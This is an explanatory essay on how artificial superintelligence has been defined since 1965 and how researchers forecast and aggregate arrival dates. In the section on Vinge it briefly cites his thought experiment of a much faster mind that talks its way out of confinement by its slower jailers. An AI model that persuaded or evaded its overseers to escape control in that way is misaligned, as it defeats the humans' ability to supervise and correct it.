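# Artificial superintelligence: how it is defined, and how ChatGPT's release changed expectations of when it might arrive

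## Basic terms, and how arrival dates are forecast

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses humans on virtually all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the one popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea dates from the 1960s. Researchers were publishing guesses about when ASI might arrive well before 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a neural network trained to predict text. They have published many more since. These guesses are hard to compare because people may mean different things by "superintelligence", and even groups that agree on the meaning may use different arithmetic to combine their members' opinions into a single year.

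### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts this as an early case of superhuman performance on a single task. Chess programs have since become far stronger than human players. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind revealed in 2017, trained for less than a day without seeing a human game and then decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning champion among programs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters confer and make one move a day against AlphaZero, and predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the humans won one.

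AlphaZero is narrow AI, meaning AI that performs well in only one domain, even if it does so better than any human. It can't draft a contract or diagnose a rash, for example.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers use the term loosely, and the essay *Keep the Future Human* warns that its definitions are particularly diverse. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, so a system with a single superhuman skill does not qualify.

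*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on two separate measures. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and it has six levels. Generality is how wide a range of tasks the system covers, and it is either "narrow" or "general". At the highest performance level, where a system outperforms every human, Stockfish and AlphaZero are classed as narrow and superintelligence as general. Deep Blue is one level lower, among systems that match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults, so it does not count as "superhuman" here, although the 2025 safety paper calls it that. People will disagree far more about where the line falls for "cognitive tasks" in general, because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

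According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid's two columns for treating generality as something a system either has or lacks, and propose five grades of it instead. Current models support this criticism. Genewein and colleagues observe that they already exceed humans in many respects but aren't general enough to count as AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start. A profile like this, far above people on some tasks and below them on others, is usually called "jagged".

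### Four choices in a definition

Anyone who defines superintelligence has to decide which tasks count. Morris and colleagues leave out physical work because, in their view, a robot body makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. They require the ability to learn new skills. OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI and not superintelligence, does so in terms of "economically valuable work". Read broadly, that includes a plumber's job, which a purely cognitive list would leave out. The charter's definition at least suggests something to measure, though Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price.

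A definition must also specify which humans the machine is compared with, such as the median person, the best individual alive or a large organisation of experts. Morris and colleagues measure the 50th percentile only among adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's written English only with that of people fluent in English. The human standard also rises as technology improves, because people perform better with better tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then using it. They therefore limit their hypothetical human experts to the technology and cultural knowledge of 2010.

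The third choice is how large the margin must be. "Outperforms" and "far surpasses" are different standards, but outside games there is seldom a scale for distinguishing them. A hundred wins to one is a clear margin at chess, but there is no agreed way to say that one legal brief is a hundred times better than another. On some tasks no margin is possible, because a competent person already gets everything right. One solution is to measure speed as well as quality. Genewein and colleagues want a superintelligence to finish the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time, or less.

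The remaining difference is how many exceptions a definition allows. Morris and colleagues set their levels by performance on "most" tasks, so on a list of 1,000 cognitive tasks, a system would need to succeed at 501. A definition that says "every" requires all 1,000. "Virtually all" falls somewhere near the top, and hardly anyone who uses the phrase says whether 990 would be enough. For a jagged system, the choice among these words can matter more than the rest of the definition, since under "every" superintelligence arrives only when the system can do the last and hardest task.

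Some writers add a condition besides performance, which a system could fail to meet even if it outperformed humans. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, describes ASI as able to surpass humans in virtually all domains and potentially to set its own goals.

### Three ways of getting a date

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that the year given is usually a median, the point at which the forecaster thinks it more likely than not that the event will have happened. An ordinary average doesn't work for someone who sees even a small chance that AGI never arrives, because the average date is then infinite or undefined. The median still exists as long as that chance is below one half.

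The best-known surveys of researchers are those by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. For each milestone they saw, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities ("how likely within 10 years, within 20?"), while the other half received fixed probabilities and supplied the years. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate a probability for every year in between.

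A survey of this kind reaches well beyond the enthusiasts and company heads who talk most about AGI, and its respondents know the technology. But knowing how to train a neural network is a different skill from predicting where the field will be in twenty years, and Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual talent for forecasting. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part. The wording of the question also strongly affects the forecasts. People who are given fixed years and asked for probabilities give systematically later forecasts than people who are given fixed probabilities and asked for years, though the two questions are logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

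**Forecasting platforms.** On a website such as Metaculus, anyone can sign up, enter a probability and change it as often as they like until the question closes. Nobody stakes money. Every question has resolution criteria, which are written conditions for deciding whether the event has occurred. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. When the outcome is known, administrators resolve the question and the site scores each forecaster. Administrators declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if its wording doesn't cover what happened. In either case nobody gets a score. Metaculus concedes that it is harder to write good questions about events further in the future.

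The main advantage of a platform over a survey is that it tracks the crowd's forecast continuously, so it shows the forecast on the day before an event and on the day after. The displayed figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example on Metaculus's help page, Alex forecasts 80% throughout, Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community figure goes from 70% to 60% and then to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. A platform's AGI forecast can likewise shift because new forecasters join, as well as because existing ones change their minds.

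Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that events the site rates at 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. That record covers only questions that have already resolved, which are mostly short-range. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not extend to distant and radically new ones such as AGI, and that the people who answer Metaculus's AGI questions seem unusually interested in AI to begin with.

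**Tournaments of superforecasters.** A superforecaster is a person with a very good record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic events. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, both superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate, to make forecasts and debate them with one another. Unlike a survey, this produces forecasts from people with a proven record who have had to hear the other side's reasons.

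The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that actually occurred, compared with 24.6% from specialists. The group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's. The organisers found no link between accuracy on the short-run questions and views on long-term risk, so a good short-run record did not show which side of the long-range argument to trust.

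### From many answers to one year

Whichever method collects the opinions, someone has to combine them. Take three people who forecast the arrival of the same, carefully defined system.

| | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2050 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 90% | before 2040 |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 2050 |
| Carla | 10% | 20% | after 2050 |
| Average of the three | 40% | 53.3% | about 2047 |
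| Median of the three | 30% | 50% | 2050 |

The AI Impacts surveys average the probabilities for each year. The average is (80 + 30 + 10) ÷ 3, or 40%, for 2040 and (90 + 50 + 20) ÷ 3, or 53.3%, for 2050. If the average rises in a straight line between those dates, it gains 1.33 points a year and reaches 50% after 7.5 years, in the middle of 2047.

Ben, the middle person, says 2050. The averaged date is earlier because an average depends on how far each person's numbers are from the middle, and Ana's are further above Ben's than Carla's are below. If Ana raised her numbers to 100% for both years, the averages would rise to 46.7% and 56.7%, and the averaged date would move to 2043. If Ana instead kept her original numbers and Carla dropped to zero for both years, the average would not reach 50% by 2050. The median stays at 2050 in both cases because Ben is still in the middle and his numbers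 have not changed.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested such choices on the AI Impacts data. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, but prefers it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. Averaging the years themselves works badly because one very late guess can dominate the result. If three people give 2035, 2050 and 2500 as the year by which arrival is 50% likely, the average is 2195, which is far from all three answers.

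Another option is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability into odds (80% becomes 4 to 1), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability. For Ana, Ben and Carla, this gives 36.5% by 2040 and 56.7% by 2050, which puts the 50% year slightly earlier than simple averaging does. The method reflects the tenfold difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely affects a simple average. However, a single answer of 0% or 100% forces the whole group to that value. Adamczewski found so many fitted curves practically at 0 or 1 that he could not use the method without first trimming the extremes.

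Choosing the average over the median does not always shift the date in the same direction. In Adamczewski's comparisons, the average at first gave a higher chance of arrival than the median, but it gave a lower chance in later decades because a minority of doubters held it down. This is one reason he advises reporting two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% years, along with the spread of individual opinion, rather than a 50% year alone. For the three people in the table, reporting only "2047" would leave out that one expects the system before 2040 and another thinks there is an 80% chance it will not arrive by the end of 2050.

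### What the date refers to

This arithmetic assumes that Ana, Ben and Carla are forecasting the same thing. If Ana means a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and Carla means one that beats large teams of experts on virtually all of them, they may not disagree about AI at all, even though their dates differ. The average of their dates is then not a forecast for either system.

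Metaculus runs one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first "general" one. In mid-2026, the community's median dates for the two were about three years apart. The harder question, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to tell it from a human. It also requires robotic skills, which 80,000 Hours considers too strict because an AI could do most remote office jobs without them. 80,000 Hours also considers the definition too loose, because a system might pass every part of it and still be unable to work on long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. The median date for this question could therefore be too early or too late as a forecast of when AI will transform research.

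Forecast dates also depend on less obvious conditions. AI Impacts asks when machines *could* do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them that way, and tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expect a war or a ban on AI research to get in the way must ignore that expectation. Metaculus counts a system only once someone has built, tested and publicly announced it, so a laboratory that kept its system secret would delay the date.

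Forecasting a date for superintelligence requires estimating both when AGI will arrive and how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether progress will level off near the human level, take decades to go further, or reach superintelligence within months.

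## Definitions of superintelligence from 1965 to 2022

The earliest definition that people still quote dates from 1965, as does the idea that superintelligence might follow quickly after human-level AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

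### Good's definition and the argument inside it

Good's definition requires the machine to surpass humans by a wide margin at every intellectual activity. The comparison group is less clear, but "any man however clever" refers to individuals, so the machine doesn't have to beat a laboratory or a law firm. It does have to beat every individual at every activity, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. No human has ever done both, so the standard is well above the abilities of the cleverest person who has ever lived.

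Good based a forecast on this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than any human engineer. It could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine.

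The first step of Good's argument holds up well. If people built the machine, and the machine can design things that no person could, then it can design something better than itself. But this step works only because Good includes machine design among the activities at which the machine surpasses people. A system that outperformed everyone at law, medicine and physics but was a mediocre AI researcher would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and his argument would not apply to it. The later steps need a further assumption that Good did not spell out.

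### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote more loosely of "greater than human intelligence". He did not specify which tasks or which humans he meant, or how much greater the intelligence had to be. He saw four routes to it: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could merge closely with their machines, or biologists could improve the human brain without any AI.

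Vinge also quotes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later writers leave this condition out when they quote Good's sentence about the last invention.

More usefully, Vinge's paper distinguishes two ways of being superhuman. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner could plan for ten years in about five minutes of the jailers' time, and Vinge has little doubt that he would talk his way out. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge finds it hard to describe, but he illustrates the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight.

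Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among those fields he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but could not calm an angry customer would not qualify. This definition is much closer to current usage than Good's, and the word "practically" allows a few exceptions, which Good's did not.

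Bostrom deliberately leaves open how a superintelligence is built and whether it is conscious. It could be a single computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, though few people would call the tissue artificial intelligence. Leaving out consciousness makes forecasting much easier, because philosophers have no agreed test for it. If a definition required consciousness, two observers could watch the same machine outperform everyone on Earth and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived.

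He does exclude companies and the scientific community, although both can do things that no individual can. He writes that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Like Vinge, Bostrom describes a weak form of superintelligence, with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. He points out that once human-level AI existed, reaching this form would take only faster chips. If processor speed doubled every 18 months, the same program would think eight times as fast after four and a half years and about a thousand times as fast after fifteen. Anyone who counts the weak form as superintelligence can therefore estimate its arrival from a date for human-level AI and a trend in hardware speed. That method doesn't work for someone persuaded by Vinge's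 argument that a dog's mind would not reach human insight however fast it ran, because they would expect superintelligence to require more than speed.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) changed the wording. There a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", and does so in "virtually all domains of interest". The "best human brains" have become simply "humans", which leaves the comparison group vaguer than it was in 1998. The book also describes three forms that a superintelligence could take:

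- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, and does it much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. In the wording that the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book, its performance "across many very general domains" has to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than other animals.

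Like Bostrom's 1998 definition, the collective form excludes today's companies, because it requires a system to outperform everything that exists now, including those companies. A million copies of a human-level AI that shared everything they learned might well qualify. The owner of such an AI could reach both the speed form and the collective form by buying more hardware, while the quality form might depend on a discovery that nobody has made.

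### Chalmers and the premise that carries the explosion

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the assumption missing from Good's argument. He first defines three terms. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence entirely by behaviour, so, like Bostrom, he leaves consciousness out of his definitions.

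Chalmers assumes, for the time being, that every system's intelligence can be given a value on a single measure, and he lists no tasks. He also stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. A human-equivalent mind running a thousand times faster is therefore not even AI+ for Chalmers, although it is a weak superintelligence for Bostrom and weakly superhuman for Vinge.

With these terms he sets out the argument in three premises:

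1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, or a deliberate effort to stop them. By "soon" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

The third premise is Good's explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ scores 100 on some scale and each generation designs a successor 10% better than itself, the scores run 110, 121, 133 and so on, and pass 10,000 in the 49th generation. But if returns diminish, every machine can design a better one, as Good said, without producing an explosion. For example, if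 a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain next time, then 2.5%, and so on, the scores run 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and never pass about 121.4.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his conclusion, but he still finds the thesis plausible. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He suggests that Turing helped give the world the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance. This is thin support for a claim about rates, because it compares only two points on the human range and gives no reason to expect the same ratio at later steps.

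The meaning of "10% better" also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He answers that only scales matching our intuitive sense of intelligence are of interest, but intuition is not much help in judging systems far above the human range.

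Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster but not more intelligent. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, when speed would become infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out. Writing about self-improving AI in general, Genewein and colleagues note that friction in natural systems usually slows runaway growth long before it gets near infinity, which produces an S-shaped curve. Nobody yet knows where AI research would begin to slow.

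Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to build the next generation of machines.

### Arbital's standard and how the definitions compare

Arbital was an online encyclopedia from the middle of the 2010s with many articles on AI risk, and LessWrong, a discussion site, now hosts its entry on superintelligence. The entry grades a machine separately in each domain, on five levels:

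- Subhuman: worse than most people.
- Par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all people most of the time, and better than most people all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than everyone by a significant margin.
- Optimal: nobody could possibly do better.

A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. "Optimal" covers tasks where performance has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, for example, two competent players always draw, so no machine can beat a careful human. Read strictly, Good's wording would therefore mean that no machine could ever be ultraintelligent.

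The entry also widens the comparison to every person and every group of people. A superintelligence's estimates should be at least as good as theirs, in the sense that none of them could predict which way it will be wrong. It may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but if a physicist can see a reason to think its estimate is 10% too low, the superintelligence will already have seen that reason and corrected for it.

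| | Tasks | Compared with | Margin | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Every individual | "Far" | None |
| Vinge | No list | Humans in general | Any | Unclear |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Fields, including creativity, wisdom and social skills | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | A few |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Domains of interest" | Humans in general | "Greatly" | A few |
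| Chalmers (AI++) | No list, one overall measure | The most intelligent human | As a human exceeds a mouse | Unclear |
| Arbital | All cognitive domains | Every person and every group | Significant, or optimal play | None |

A system that is far better than everyone at 990 of a thousand cognitive tasks but only average at the other ten would very probably meet both of Bostrom's definitions and fail Good's and Arbital's. Whether it would be an AI++ depends on how those ten tasks count toward the overall measure, which Chalmers doesn't specify.

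### A measure without humans in it

The definitions in the table all compare superintelligence with people and describe the gap in words like "far". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid both. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) first defines intelligence informally, drawing on psychologists' definitions, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

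In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a right answer. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. Almost any task fits this format, with the reward standing in for the goal. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that no single game can swamp the rest. An agent's universal intelligence is then

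Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all environments with capped rewards that a computer program could, in principle, describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high one. Each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight in the sum.

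Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

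A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The specialist below plays a board game perfectly, and the generalist is moderately good at everything. (Real environments have far longer programs than these.)

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two buttons pay in alternation | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
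| A small board game | 3 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Plain average | | | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.425 | 0.55 |

The specialist's score is 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.425. The generalist's is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.55. The specialist would have the higher plain average, but the weights put the generalist ahead. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low universal intelligence for the same reason. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a tiny weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. They rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one.

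In the toy case, an agent that earned the full reward in every environment would score 0.875. In the full measure, the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by 2^(−K), discards those that its experience contradicts, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. Legg and Hutter present it as their "super intelligent agent", and Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical end point of machine intelligence in their 2026 account of progress from AGI to ASI.

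AIXI cannot be built because it depends on K, which is incomputable. Finding K means finding the shortest program that does a job, and some of the shorter candidates run forever, with no general way to tell that they will. Exact scores on the scale are incomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggest an approximation in which a tester generates environment programs at random and runs the agent in each. Four years later, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) set out to approximate the measure and described the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

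A more basic problem for dating superintelligence is that the measure has no threshold. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would fall on the scale, so "far above human" can't be given a score. They even wonder whether people would do badly compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing human sight and hearing.

### The choice of reference machine

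The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call their choice of language the reference machine, and in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they picked one and fixed it. Switching to another changes any K by at most a constant number of bits, but K is in an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

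If a second language in the toy case gives the board game the one-bit program and requires three bits for the single button that gives a reward, the specialist's score rises to 0.725 and the generalist's falls to 0.4, although neither agent has changed. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes his more extreme result that, for any environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment almost alone determines how agents rank.

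Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such guarantee in general. Their proof uses a language in which one environment, which they call "hell", has a very short program. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, such as always pressing the left button, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An AIXI agent that starts with this language assigns hell a high probability, so it doesn't deviate unless it already expects very little reward, and so never learns that it isn't in hell.

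An AIXI designed for one reference machine can follow a terrible fixed policy, so its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights. Any computable policy can score close to the maximum with a suitable choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These languages are contrived, and no engineer would choose one. With a reasonable language, the measure still ranks a broad learner above a chess computer, and Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which languages are reasonable. When two capable agents have similar scores, their ranking may depend more on the choice of language than on the agents' abilities.

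### Is there one scale at all?

A more radical objection is that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, whatever the formula. Kelly (2017), a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

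Kelly separately argued that human minds aren't general-purpose and that no mind could be, because engineers can never optimise everything at once. In his view, a machine built to do everything would be like a Swiss army knife, worse at each job than a specialised tool. He expected AI to develop as physical machines had. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

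François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made a related case later that year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that a brain achieves little without a body, a culture and other people. He wrote that science already improves its own tools, yet progresses at a roughly steady pace while consuming ever more resources. This last point is an argument for diminishing returns, directed more at the proportionality thesis than at any definition of superintelligence.

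Psychologists have argued for a century about whether intelligence should be measured on one scale or many. Legg and Hutter's survey of the field ranges from Charles Spearman, who found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, to J. P. Guilford, who divided the intellect into 120 categories. Spearman's correlation has held up well among humans, but it gives little support to a single scale for machines. Legg and Hutter note that a set of programs, each written for one type of IQ question, could together earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else.

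A better reply to Kelly's first claim is that "smarter than humans" doesn't need a single scale. A machine that does better than people on every dimension is ahead however the dimensions are weighted, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events wins under any scoring system. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 response from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, also found Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing. Good, Bostrom and Arbital all compare machine and human field by field, so this part of the objection doesn't undermine their definitions. It does count against Vinge's "greater" intelligence and Chalmers's ladder, because a distance like the one between a human and a mouse makes sense only if there is a scale to measure it on.

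Chalmers had anticipated the problem seven years before Kelly's essay and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, because better programmers write programs that program better still. It also requires that increases in this ability lead to increases in other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Kelly's first claim does not refute this version, but the version depends on a correlation between abilities that nobody has established for machines. Chalmers calls the extent of that correlation an open question, and suggests that skill at science is more likely than happiness to increase with the first ability.

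Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied to Chollet in 2017 that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible problems, including those in worlds of pure noise where nothing can be learned, while the real world is full of regularities. Legg and Hutter's measure similarly gives more weight to environments with a simple pattern to find. Yudkowsky's argument answers Chollet's use of the theorem, but it leaves open how capable a single system can become in practice.

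Kelly's claim about trade-offs applies to the definitions that his first claim missed. If no single system can beat people at everything, nothing will ever meet Good's standard or Arbital's. That is a prediction about engineering, and the evidence since 2017 has gone against much of it. Kelly expected a general-purpose system, like a Swiss army knife, to be mediocre at each job. Genewein and colleagues say that by 2026 frontier AI models had, among other things, produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and carried out a search that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed, as they are in a brain. A machine can add hardware, or pass a chess position to a chess program and report the move.

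Still, many impressive results don't show that a machine surpasses people at every task. Because Bostrom wrote "virtually all", a machine could meet his definition even if people remained better at a few tasks. Under Good's definition or Arbital's, one such task would be enough for Kelly to be right.

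## What experts expected before ChatGPT

In the decade before ChatGPT, surveys of AI researchers mostly gave a median date for human-level AI between 2040 and the early 2060s. They gave no such date for superintelligence because respondents were asked only how soon it would follow human-level AI.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, of whom 170 replied. The respondents came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, two AGI conferences in Oxford, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and a list of the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

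Müller and Bostrom expected terms like "human-level" and "AGI" to put some people off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should have explained "most". Many people work in driving, sales and cleaning, so a machine might be able to do most workers' jobs but still be unable to do most professions.

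The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The most-cited authors gave it a 50% chance by 2050, compared with 2040 for the AGI group. These figures exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did at the 90% level. Counting those answers as later than any year would move the 90% date beyond 2075.

The sample is the survey's main weakness. The computer scientist Toby Walsh noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents came from the AGI conferences, and that people who work on AGI may tend to expect it early. Some sceptics also refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got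 three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics had been less likely to respond.

An older poll suggests that results depend heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 attendees said when they expected machines to first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

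### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, rather than a hand-picked group. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. Grace and colleagues kept the name high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but defined it much more strictly: unaided machines must "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". From here on, HLMI has this stricter meaning.

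The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count made much difference.

The stricter definition produced later dates than Müller and Bostrom's, as one would expect. But Walsh had put the easier "typical human" standard to a larger group, and Grace and colleagues report his medians as 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Those dates are at least twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's for almost the same machine, so who was surveyed probably explains at least as much of the difference as the wording does.

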